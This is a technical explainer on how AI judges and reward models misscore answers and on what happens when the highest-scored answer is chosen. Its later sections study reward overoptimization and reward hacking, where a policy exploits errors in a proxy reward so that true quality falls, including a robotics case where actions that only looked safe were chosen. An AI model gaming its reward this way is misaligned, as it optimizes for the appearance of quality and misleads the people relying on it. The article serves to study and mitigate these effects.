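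Son and colleagues averaged the scores from 64 runs for each solution, which may explain why the crowding of scores near 10 did not do more harm. The larger Qwen3 ranked a correct solution above a wrong one 69% of the time, almost as often as the larger GPT-OSS (71%), but its first choice was correct only 63% of the time, compared with 67% for GPT-OSS.

A user could also send the closest decisions to a better grader, but the gap between the two highest scores doesn't help find them if it is nearly always zero. Landesberg assumed that a user could check a quarter of the prompts and compared ways of choosing which ones. Choosing by the gap achieved only 5% of the possible improvement over choosing at random. Asking the judge for a 95% confidence range and checking the prompts with the widest ranges achieved 26%. The ranges were still too narrow, as they contained the reference score only 74%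 of the time.

### Why some judges compress and others saturate

GPT-5 rarely gave full marks to the best clock drawings, yet it gave most answers to a chat prompt the same score. One likely reason is that Landesberg's instructions did not describe any of the scores. They asked GPT-5 to consider helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, but a competent answer meets all four criteria, and nothing in the instructions explains what would make one worth 95 instead of 90. Describing the scores does not fully solve the problem, as Qwen3's mathematics scores show.

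The range of numbers an AI judge is given can also change its scores. When Kim and colleagues asked for scores between 6.0 and 7.0, 16% of the converted scores differed by more than 10 points out of 100 from those given on a scale of 0 to 5. With a range of 6.2 to 7.2, 82% did. A plausible explanation is that the judge stopped at the round number 7.0, which converts to only 80 out of 100 on the second range. If so, the judge would appear to withhold top marks when it had only mistaken 7.0 for the top of the scale. Changing the range moved scores more on tasks that call for judgment than on those with checkable answers.

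Difficult tasks can make a judge uncertain, so that it scores near the middle, but a judge that deducts marks for faults will give full marks to any work whose faults it can't find. Son and colleagues found that the gap between their judges' average scores for correct and wrong solutions shrank sharply as the problems got harder. They also examined 112 wrong solutions that GPT-OSS-120B had scored above average and found that 71% left out steps a reader would need to check the argument.

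Finally, the scores depend on the quality of the work. Student essays usually contain visible faults, which may partly explain why Sunkavalli's judges marked even the strongest ones far below the human scores. Answers from modern language models contain fewer. Suppose a judge gives full marks to every answer above a fixed standard, and quality follows a normal curve. If the average answer just meets the standard, four answers will all get full marks about 6% of the time. If the average improves by one standard deviation, this happens half the time, and after two it happens 91% of the time. As models improve, the same judge therefore separates their answers less often.

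## Where reward models go wrong

Reward models score answers to many decimal places, so they rarely give two answers the same score and do not cluster them at the top of the range as AI judges do. However, a difference between two rewards need not reflect a difference in quality. Reward models learn from people's choices between pairs of answers, which show which answer someone preferred but not by how much.

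### Training on comparisons

The formula in the first section for predicting these choices is called the Bradley–Terry model. With σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), it gives the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b as

P(a beats b) = σ(r_a − r_b).

In each training step, the reward model scores both answers. Let Δ be the reward of the answer the person preferred minus the reward of the other. The loss, which training minimizes, is −log σ(Δ). Training raises the preferred answer's reward and lowers the other's in proportion to the size of the loss's slope, 1 − σ(Δ). This is the probability the model assigned to the answer the person rejected, so the model changes most when it assigned a low probability to the person's choice.

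| Gap between the rewards | Predicted chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer | Training signal if they do | Training signal if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 0.998 |

If many people compare the same two answers and a share p prefer the first, the average signal is p − σ(Δ), where Δ is now the first answer's reward minus the second's. Training settles where the predicted probability, σ(Δ), equals p. At a true gap of 4, about one choice in 56 goes against the better answer, and at a gap of 6, about one in 400 does. Only the frequency of these rare choices distinguishes the two gaps, so the model learns little about how far apart clearly different answers are.

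Careless labels can hide large score gaps. If people pick the wrong answer by mistake in 2% of comparisons, no answer can win more than 98% of the time, so no gap can look larger than ln(0.98/0.02), or about 3.9.

An answer that wins every comparison has no finite best-fitting score. If it beats the same rival ten times out of ten, the probability of that result is 0.62 at a score gap of 3 and 0.94 at a gap of 5, and it approaches 1 as the gap grows. For an answer that always loses, the fit keeps improving as its score falls. If people compare each pair only once, every preferred answer has a perfect record within its pair.

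In practice, rewards stay finite because the model uses the same parameters for all answers and because developers stop training early. They usually make a single pass over the data, though *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that a second pass sometimes helped. The size of an extreme reward can therefore depend on how long training lasted as well as on which answers people chose.

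It would help to know how strongly people prefer one response to another. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, point out that if someone strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, we can infer that B is better than C without comparing them. Their method estimates strength from signals such as how quickly people choose or how much they agree. On artificial data with simulated response times, it needed only 61% to 83% as much data to match ordinary Bradley–Terry training.

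### Close pairs and extreme scores

One prediction of the Bradley–Terry model is that ordering errors should be most common when answers are close in quality. Suppose each reward equals the answer's true score plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model then ranks the worse answer higher 36% of the time when the true gap is 0.5, 8% when it is 2 and 0.2% when it is 4. People's choices are also least consistent for close pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, warns that labels for very similar answers may be noisy and expensive.

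The other prediction is that scores should be least certain at both ends of the range. A comparison provides the most information about an answer's score when the other answer is about equally good. If Δ is the gap between the two scores, the information is σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)), which is 0.25 at a gap of 0 and 0.018 at a gap of 4. Excellent and terrible answers have far fewer near-equals in the data than average answers do.

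Suppose true scores follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 2, and we compare one answer with 100 randomly drawn answers whose scores we know. The standard error of its estimated score is 0.26 if the answer is average and 0.46 if it is two standard deviations above or below average. Test scores in log-odds show the same pattern for the same reason.

*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) describes a related sensitivity when preference probabilities are near 0 or 1. For example, winning 99 of 100 comparisons instead of 98 raises the estimated score gap from 3.9 to 4.6, while winning 51 instead of 50 raises it by only 0.04.

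An uncertain score can still produce a correct ranking. An excellent answer whose reward could be anywhere between 6 and 10 still ranks above an answer with a reward of 0. The uncertainty matters when we compare the answer with other excellent answers or use the size of the reward.

### Errors by quality gap

Studies from 2022 and 2024 suggest that reward models are more accurate when the gap between two answers' scores is larger. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues sorted pairs of answers by the difference in reward and checked how often people preferred the higher-scoring one. For a model trained only on helpfulness, that rate closely followed the Bradley–Terry curve. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part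 II* (2024), researchers trained ten reward models on the same data in different orders. The more strongly the ten favoured the answer that people had chosen, the more often GPT-4 chose it too.

Reward models also do worse where people disagree. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used open-ended requests with many reasonable answers and collected ratings and preferences from 25 people for each item. Reward models' scores matched the human ratings less closely for answers of similar overall quality that the annotators disagreed about. Some of this mismatch may be unavoidable, because a single score cannot match the ratings of 25 people who want different things.

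*RewardBench 2* tests whether a reward model can pick the one correct answer out of four. The best model in Malik and colleagues' comparison, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, chose correctly 98% of the time when the wrong answers were off topic, 85% when they contained factual errors and 66% when they broke a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter u. Accuracy may have differed because small faults are harder to detect than large ones, but the tasks also differ in other ways.

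A large score gap does not guarantee that a reward model has ranked two answers correctly. Bai and colleagues found a few pairs that their model got badly wrong, and in all of them the better answer admitted ignorance while the worse one was impressive but misleading. In the worst case, the model strongly favoured a detailed but subtly wrong answer about how American presidential elections work. People had written both answers, whereas the training data contained only answers from language models. The Bradley–Terry curve describes errors on familiar kinds of answers and may be a poor guide to errors on unfamiliar ones.

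### Equally good answers

A reward model should give two equally good answers about the same score. *RewardBench 2* includes questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four reward models on these questions in *Discretizing Reward Models*, counting two rewards as equal if they differed by no more than 10% of the spread for that question. The models scored right answers above wrong ones in 93% to 99% of pairs, but gave equally good answers equal rewards in only 35% to 45% of pairs.

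One example asks for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. An earlier Skywork model gave a reward of −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 18 means odds of about 66 million to one that a person would prefer Djokovic. Farah also scored slightly below Jack Sock, who did not win a title that year.

Accuracy tests can miss such errors. Viswanathan and colleagues consider a model whose rewards rise in equal steps with quality, plus noise of less than half a step. The noise never changes the order of two answers of different quality, so the model scores 100% on a test made up of such pairs. But equally good answers still get different rewards, and a policy trained on those rewards can learn whatever causes the differences. Viswanathan and colleagues assume equal noise at every level of quality,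 which they say is probably not true in practice.

They also tried to remove the spurious differences. To estimate how uncertain each reward was, they ran the model four times with a random 2% of its network switched off. They grouped answers with similar rewards and gave each group a single score. With the reward model GRM, the share of equally good pairs that got equal scores rose from 41% to 79%, but the share of right answers scoring above wrong ones fell from 97% to 83%.

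Training data can create these differences. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) shows that if people consider two answers equal but have to choose one, the reward model learns distorted preference strengths. Random choices tend to cancel out over many similar pairs, unlike labels that always favour the same kind of answer.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a reward model that was trained further on its own rankings. The model gave two equally correct answers, "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", rewards of 7.719 and 7.469. The procedure treated the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, and trained the model to widen the gap between them. At a gap of 0.25, the training signal is still 0.44, close to the maximum of 0.5 for a correctly ordered pair, even though these answers differed only in wording.

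### Errors by reward level

As a policy improves, more pairs of its answers are close in quality and near the top of the score range. Suppose each answer is either right or wrong. If the policy gets half of them right, 50% of random pairs contain one right and one wrong answer. If it gets 90% right, only 18% do, and in 81% of pairs both answers are right. The answers in those pairs can differ only in style or explanation.

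A policy's answers to the same request may also be similar. Jiang and colleagues generated 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. The average similarity among a model's 50 answers to a request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, compared with between 0.1 and 0.2 for answers to different requests. Large differences in quality are presumably less common among similar answers.

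Few studies report reward models' errors by reward level. In one of the earliest to do so, Bai and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they raised the minimum score required of both answers in a test pair. They gave three reasons: sophisticated answers may be harder to judge, the training data contain few excellent answers, and two high-scoring answers usually have similar scores.

The last reason could account for a large drop by itself. Suppose rewards follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 2, and people choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. The higher-scoring answer will win about 83% of comparisons between random pairs. If both answers come from the top 10%, the average score gap is about 60% smaller, and the higher-scoring answer will win only about 68%, the same as when both come from the bottom 10%. We would have to compare pairs with equal score gaps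 at different levels to find out whether reward models are worse at judging excellent work.

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also found lower accuracy at the top of the score range. It tested rewards based on rubrics, in which one language model writes a list of yes-or-no criteria and another checks which of them an answer meets. These rewards agreed with GPT-4.1 on which answer was better in 66% of pairs from a weak model but only 40% of pairs from a stronger one. Refining the criteria with examples of very good answers raised the figures to as much as 70% and 49%.

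These numbers overstate how often the rewards put answers in the wrong order, because Zhang and colleagues counted ties as errors. Good answers may often meet the same criteria and tie, which would explain how accuracy could fall below the 50% expected from guessing. Pairs from the stronger model may also have been closer in quality. These rewards come from checklists, not a Bradley–Terry model, so they resemble the scores of AI judges in the previous section.

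Other recent studies focus on the highest rewards. *Whether or Where?* (2026) compares the top 1%, 5% and 10% of answers with the rest. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) finds that rewards for wrong answers are lower on average but often more variable.

### Scores for the policy's own answers

A reward model that is accurate on a fixed test set may be less accurate when a policy trains on its rewards. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that during training the reward model scores only the policy's own answers, which may differ greatly from those in the test set.

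The gaps between the policy's answers may be smaller than those in the test set. The reward model from earlier, whose noise has a standard deviation of 1, orders 85% of pairs correctly on a test set divided equally between gaps of 0.5, 2 and 4. If the policy's answers differ by only 0.5, the same reward model orders 64% correctly. The policy may also produce kinds of answers that were rare or absent in the reward model's training data, and training the policy favours answers whose rewards are too high.

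How well a reward model's test score predicts its performance in practice seems to depend on how it is used. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers from one language model. The reward models' scores on *RewardBench 2* correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose. But when 17 reward models were used to train policies, the scores were poor predictors of how good the policies would be. Most decent reward models produced similarly good policies, while some with high scores produced much worse ones because they came from a different base model than the policy or had been trained on different prompts.

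Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart a reward model scores two answers. A correct ranking counts the same whether the gap is 0.1, which means 52% confidence, or 4. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether confidence drops when prompts contain typing errors or irrelevant details, or when answers come in a different format or language.

Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half and used one of the models to train a policy. The two models gave the policy's answers similar scores at first, but at higher rewards the model not used to train the policy gave lower scores than the other. This doesn't prove that reward models are noisier at high scores, because a policy trained on one model's rewards tends to produce answers that this model overrates. The other model would therefore score them lower even if both were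 equally noisy at every level.

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) compared rewards directly with whether answers were correct. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B (the policy), on mathematics problems. The reward was a larger model's estimate of the probability that each answer was correct. An answer key, withheld from both models, let them check all 25,600 answers that the policy produced in each training run.

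Researchers tested two ways of getting a reward, the probability that an answer is correct, from the same 27-billion-parameter model. One used an extra layer trained to make decisions. The other offered "correct" and "incorrect" as lettered options and read the probability the model gave each letter. They adjusted both beforehand on 1,024 answers from other models. To measure calibration error, they sorted the rewards into ten bands and compared the average reward in each band with the share of answers that were right. The average difference was 0.074 for the trained layer and 0.141 for the option probabilities.

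Much of this error came from rewards that were too low overall. On average, rewards from the trained layer were 0.04 to 0.06 below the true share of correct answers, and rewards from the option probabilities were 0.09 to 0.13 below it. Lowering every reward by the same amount doesn't change how answers rank, and the two methods differed much less in how well they ranked answers. The trained layer scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one 95.6% of the time, compared with 94.3% for the option probabilities.

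The rewards were less reliable on problems that the policy usually got wrong. In a separate run on such problems, the trained layer gave an average probability of 0.28, although only 17% of the answers were right. It scored about 65% of the right answers and 9–10% of the wrong ones above 0.5. Because wrong answers were much more common, roughly four in ten of the answers that scored above 0.5 were wrong.

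These results come from single runs with one small policy, on answers that can be checked against a key, and they do not measure a reward model trained on comparisons. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested such a model, from Skywork, on answers from other language models. Converting its rewards directly into probabilities gave an average of 0.90, although only 47% of the answers were right. But its rewards have no natural zero, and their level can differ from prompt to prompt, as *Poolwise* (2026) points out.

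Agnihotri and Kapoor also give one of the few direct measurements of accuracy at the top of the range. They checked answers from other models that their trained layer, before any adjustment, had given a probability above 0.9. In tests of mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, 87% to 94% of these answers were right, compared with only about 75% in graduate-level science and programming. Nearly half of the programming answers scored above 0.9, and they suggest that a model that reads code without running it can't identify which programs will fail a hidden test.

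## What happens to errors when the highest-scored answer is chosen

When the highest-scored answer is chosen, a grading error matters only if it changes which answer comes first. Overrating a poor answer does no harm if another answer still scores higher. But if the grader can't tell the best few answers apart, most of the benefit of having many to choose from can be lost.

### How selection favours high scores

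In best-of-n, a language model writes n answers to a prompt and the user keeps the one with the highest score. The probability that this winner comes from the top 5% of the model's scores is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, since it misses that range only if all n answers do. The probability is 19% for n = 4, 56% for n = 16 and 96% for n = 64. If u is the fraction of the model's answers that score lower than the winner, u has the density nuⁿ⁻¹. With n = 64, an answer at the 90th percentile is therefore about 760 times less likely to win than one at the top.

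Training also shifts the policy toward higher-scored answers. Developers usually maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the model it started from. To compute the KL divergence, they take the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, and average it over the new policy's answers. Under the policy that maximises this objective, each answer's probability is its starting probability times exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

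With β = 0.5, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's relative probability by 7.4, and two extra points multiply it by 55. If the starting model's rewards follow a standard normal curve, this weighting moves the curve up by 1/β without changing its width. The average reward then rises from 0 to 2, and 64% of answers score in the range that only the top 5% reached before. Real training only approximates this ideal policy.

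Best-of-n also has a KL divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, which allows a rough comparison between the two methods. The divergence is 0.64 for n = 4 and 3.2 for n = 64, compared with 2 for the policy just described.

### Five graders choosing from 100 answers

Suppose a model writes 100 answers whose quality follows a standard normal curve, and a grader chooses the one it scores highest. The table compares five graders, with ties broken at random.

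| Grader | Mean squared error of the scores | Average quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 2.51 |
| Compresses evenly, halving every score | 0.25 | 2.51 |
| Makes errors of at most 0.5, only on qualities between −1 and 1 | at most 0.17 | 2.51 |
| Adds independent standard normal noise | 1.00 | 1.77 |
| Gives the whole top tenth the same score | 0.04 | 1.75 |

The perfect grader always picks the best of the 100 answers, which has an average quality of 2.51 when quality follows a standard normal distribution. The compressing grader halves every score, so it underrates that answer but still picks it, because the order of the scores doesn't change.

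The third grader can put mediocre answers in the wrong order, but it never scores those answers above 1.5. In 99.9% of cases, at least one of the 100 answers has a true quality above 1.5. The grader scores such answers correctly, so it picks the best one. The rare mistakes lower the average quality of the chosen answers by less than 0.001. This depends on the errors being small. If they could reach 3, the grader would sometimes pick an average answer.

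An answer that the noisy grader scores at s = q + e has an average quality of s/2, as shown earlier. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest of 100 averages 3.55, and the answer with that score has an average quality of half that, or 1.77.

The last grader is accurate up to a quality of 1.28 and gives 1.28 to everything better. Usually about ten of the 100 answers reach this cap, and the grader picks one of them at random. Their average quality is 1.75. This grader's scores have a much smaller mean squared error than the noisy grader's, but its choices are slightly worse because all of its errors are on answers that could be chosen.

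The number of answers determines which of these two graders is better. With ten answers, the capped grader's choices average 1.47 and the noisy grader's 1.09, compared with 1.54 for a perfect grader. With 1,000 answers, the capped grader's average rises only to 1.75, while the noisy grader reaches 2.29 and the perfect one 3.24. Saturation therefore does more harm when more answers reach the top score. Landesberg found so many ties with GPT-5 that they led to worse choices even among four answers.

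### The optimizer's curse

The noisy grader's chosen answer has an average score of 3.55 and an average quality of 1.77, so its score is about twice its quality. The scores are unbiased at every level of quality, but the highest score tends to go to a good answer that was also scored too high by chance. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this happens whenever people choose the option with the highest estimate and expect it to be worth that much.

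Their simplest example of the optimizer's curse has three options that are all worth exactly zero. The estimates are unbiased, with independent normal errors and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average, even though no other choice would have been better.

The disappointment shrinks when the options differ more in value. If neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54. At three standard deviations, the figures are 98% and 0.07. The original paper gave an average of 0.22 at one standard deviation, but Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected it after finding an error in their simulation.

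The remedy is to combine each estimate with what was known beforehand, as the hedging grader did. Halving the noisy grader's scores lowers the chosen answer's average score to 1.77, which equals its average quality, but does not change which answer is chosen.

Shrinking each score toward the mean according to its noise can improve the choice when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one answer scores 3 with a noise variance of 1, and another scores 2 with a noise variance of 0.25. If quality follows a standard normal curve, their expected qualities are 3/2 = 1.5 and 2/1.25 = 1.6, so the lower-scored answer is the better choice. Best-of-n would pick the other answer because it compares only the scores, and an ordinary reward model doesn't estimate how reliable each score is.

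### When choosing from more answers makes the result worse

None of the five graders chooses worse answers as n grows, but real reward models sometimes do. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). To avoid paying for large numbers of human ratings, they treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true judge of quality and called its scores gold. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on those labels. They then selected answers with high proxy scores, or trained a model to produce them, and measured how the gold scores changed.

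The proxy scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-n followed

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy (this β is not the strength of a KL penalty). The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning they used R = d(α − β log d).

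Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty made training settle closer to the starting model, much like stopping early, but did not raise the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the rise and fall as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

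Independent normal noise cannot explain the fall. It makes the chosen answer worse than its score suggests, on average, but answers with higher scores are still better on average than answers with lower ones. Gao and colleagues concluded that their reward models must have had a different kind of noise or some other kind of error.

A grader's errors may fall among the best answers. Suppose a grader ranks everything correctly except that it reverses the order of the top 5%. With 20 answers, usually only one is in that group, and the average quality of the chosen answer is 1.75. With 40 answers, the average rises to 1.84. With 100, several answers are usually in the top 5% and the grader picks the worst of them, so the average drops to 1.76. With 1,000, it drops to 1.65, roughly the quality at the bottom of the top 5%.

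Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, ran a similar experiment on 60,000 answers to one prompt. They made the proxy score equal to the true score except at the very top, where the two moved in opposite directions. True quality rose and then fell as n increased. They also proved that under best-of-n, average true quality has at most one turning point. They call reward hacking inevitable, but under their theorem quality could also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise, depending on the errors in the proxy score.

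The amount of training data also limits the gain. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) model answers as independent draws from a normal curve with standard deviation σ, some of which people have compared in pairs. They prove that no method can gain more than

σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. The limit involving M has a simple explanation. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and nothing is known about the rest, so the gain cannot exceed that of the best relevant answer among those 2M. In practice a reward model can also learn about answers that resemble the ones people compared, which this model leaves out.

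Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score at any n up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy, this peak closely followed √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons (r² = 0.992), but log M fitted almost as well (r² = 0.990). Either way, returns diminish quickly. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) rises by only 40%.

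### More cautious ways of choosing

A reward model can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about the answers it scores highest. If its mean squared error over all answers is 0.01, one answer in a hundred could be wrong by a full point while the rest are scored perfectly. A sample of 100 answers has a 63% chance of including such an answer, and if its score is a point too high, it may well be chosen. In general, if the mean squared error is ε², answers that appear about once in n draws can be wrong by as much as √(nε²). Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that the loss from best-of-n can grow at about this rate, so the best n balances the chance of finding a good answer against the risk of choosing an overrated one.

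Soft best-of-n hedges against errors in the proxy score r by choosing at random among the n answers, with probabilities proportional to exp(λr). At λ = 0 all answers are equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. In Khalaf and colleagues' experiment, when the proxy misscored only the top 5% of answers, the best λ gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50. Finding that λ requires some true scores, and they suggest getting these from a stronger but more expensive grader.

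Huang and colleagues give each answer a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold and ignore answers that score below the threshold, so a single extreme score has less influence than under exponential weighting. They prove that the method's performance never drops below a guaranteed level, however large n becomes.

In the tests, the cautious method helped most when the reward model was weak. Both methods chose from 8,192 answers by the small language model Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Compared with the model's ordinary answers, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% with the weakest of four reward models, while the cautious method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the cautious method by 12.4%. Many of the differences were too small to rule out chance.

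Another approach is to estimate how unreliable each score is. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal activations on a language model's typical answers. The network's prediction error is larger on unusual answers, so they subtract it from the reward. They tested this on three sets of problems, choosing from n answers per problem, with n up to 512. The table gives the percentage of chosen answers that were correct at the best n and at n = 512.

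| Method of choosing | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward minus prediction error | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Lowest prediction error only | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

Caution greatly reduced the losses at large n. But on two of the three sets, ignoring the reward and choosing the most typical answer worked best, and on GSM8K this did almost as well as the combination. Much of the improvement may therefore come from avoiding strange answers rather than from using the reward better. The network was trained only on GSM8K problems, so the other two sets also tested whether it worked on unfamiliar material.

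The right amount of caution may depend on the prompt. Hsu, Lei and Chen (*Best-of-Tails*, 2026) estimate the shape of the upper end of each prompt's score distribution and adjust the weighting along a scale from bold to cautious. They report better results than fixed strategies on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences.

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) controlled the grader's errors in a robotics test. A robot-control model proposed up to 75 short sequences of actions, and a simulator scored them for progress and safety. Going from one candidate to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 49.8% with an accurate simulator, but only to 47.0% when the researchers added errors to it.

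This average includes some large declines. In one group of tasks near simulated human hands, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. Khattar and colleagues chose such cases because they showed the effect clearly, so these cases are not typical.

Rejecting every action that the simulator predicted would be unsafe did not solve the problem. When the errors were in the predicted positions of objects, the number of unsafe actions chosen under this rule rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75, because more candidates meant more chances to find an action that only looked safe. Soft selection raised safe completion by about four percentage points when the simulator was wrong about how strongly the robot arm responded, but it made little difference when the errors were in the objects' positions.

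### *Chasing the Tail*: the theorem

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang et al., ICLR 2026) makes the most direct argument that accuracy matters most at the top of the score range. It analyses the ideal policy under a KL penalty to examine how much harm a reward model does by misjudging different parts of the range.

The theorem assumes that the starting model's answers have true qualities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The score is a fixed function of quality, and the scores are also spread evenly between 0 and 1. In effect, the reward model can put the answers in the wrong order but cannot change the overall distribution of scores. If q(u) is the true quality of the answers that score u, the ideal policy's average quality is

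∫ q(u) exp(u/β) du / ∫ exp(u/β) du,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. This is a weighted average of true quality, and the weights grow exponentially with the score. The KL divergence depends only on β, so reward models with different errors can be compared at the same distance from the starting model. Because quality is spread evenly, the average quality is also the policy's win rate, the probability that one of its answers beats a random answer from the starting model.

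Zhang and colleagues considered reward models that reverse the order of answers in one part of the score range and order them correctly elsewhere. Their formula gives the following win rates at two strengths of optimization, β = 0.1 and β = 0.02. The KL divergence is about the same as for best-of-9 at β = 0.1 and about the same as for best-of-50 at β = 0.02.

| Answers in reverse order | Win rate at β = 0.1 | Win rate at β = 0.02 |
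|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Worst half | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Best half | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Best tenth | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| All except the best tenth | 0.64 | 0.97 |

Reversing the ranking of the best half of answers removes most of the gain and does more damage as optimization gets stronger, while reversing the worst half does almost no harm. Zhang and colleagues conclude that overoptimization comes mainly from errors at the high end, and that a reward model only needs to rank the best answers correctly.

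The harder the policy is optimized, the narrower the range of top answers the reward model needs to score accurately. At β = 0.02, a reward model that is accurate only on the top tenth of answers does better than one that is accurate only on the rest. At β = 0.1, the second model does much better, because 37% of the policy's answers still score below the top tenth. Zhang and colleagues found that ranking the top 40% correctly was enough for nearly ideal results.

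The assumption about true quality is less restrictive than it looks, since replacing each quality value with its percentile always spreads the values evenly. The assumptions about the scores matter more. If the score is a fixed function of quality, equally good answers always get equal scores, which rules out noise. Assuming evenly spread scores also rules out ties at the top and very large rewards. The theorem therefore shows only the effect of systematic misordering and does not cover the noisy or capped graders above.

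### *Chasing the Tail*: better rubrics

Training a reward model to recognise the best answers requires examples of them, which the starting model rarely produces. If one answer in a hundred is excellent, a batch of 16 has a 15% chance of containing at least one excellent answer and a 1% chance of containing at least two to compare.

Stronger models can supply excellent answers for training a reward model, but the reward model may then learn to recognise those models' style. Zhang and colleagues tested this on medical questions. They trained reward models on pairs of answers from either the policy's own starting model, Qwen3-8B-Base, or the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and used each reward model to train a policy. GPT-4.1 compared the policies' answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a more fully trained version of the starting model. The policies' win rate was 26.8% with the starting model's pairs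 and 22.4% with Gemini's.

Using both sets raised the win rate to 30.7%, but the score on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by experts, stayed at about 0.30. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the extra examples taught the reward model superficial features that appeal to GPT-4.1. The combined set was still small, and they note that other researchers have succeeded with up to 20 million high-quality examples.

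Their alternative is to use the excellent answers to write better rubrics. GPT-4.1 writes the first yes-or-no criteria and weights them from 1 to 3. GPT-4.1-mini checks each answer against the criteria, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets. GPT-4.1 then receives the current rubric and two strong answers, identifies what distinguishes the answers, and adds or rewrites criteria to capture the difference. In the repeated version, each round rescores all the candidate answers with the new rubric and uses the two highest-scoring ones as the next pair.

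In one example, two answers correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes, and both scored 18 out of 20. The revised rubric added a criterion that the answer call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, and only one of them did. With this and other changes, the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the quality of the examples matters by comparing "good" answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also tried a more varied set from 16 leading models. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each set of rubrics, using 5,000 prompts per subject, except for finance, which had 1,147. The win rates are again against Qwen3-8B, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

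| Training method | General win rate | Health win rate | HealthBench score | Finance win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 10.8% | 0.172 | 5.8% |
| Imitating great answers | 35.9% | 25.8% | 0.300 | 26.0% |
| First rubric, no examples | 31.3% | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% |
| Rubric refined with one good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% |
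| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 0.335 | 48.9% |
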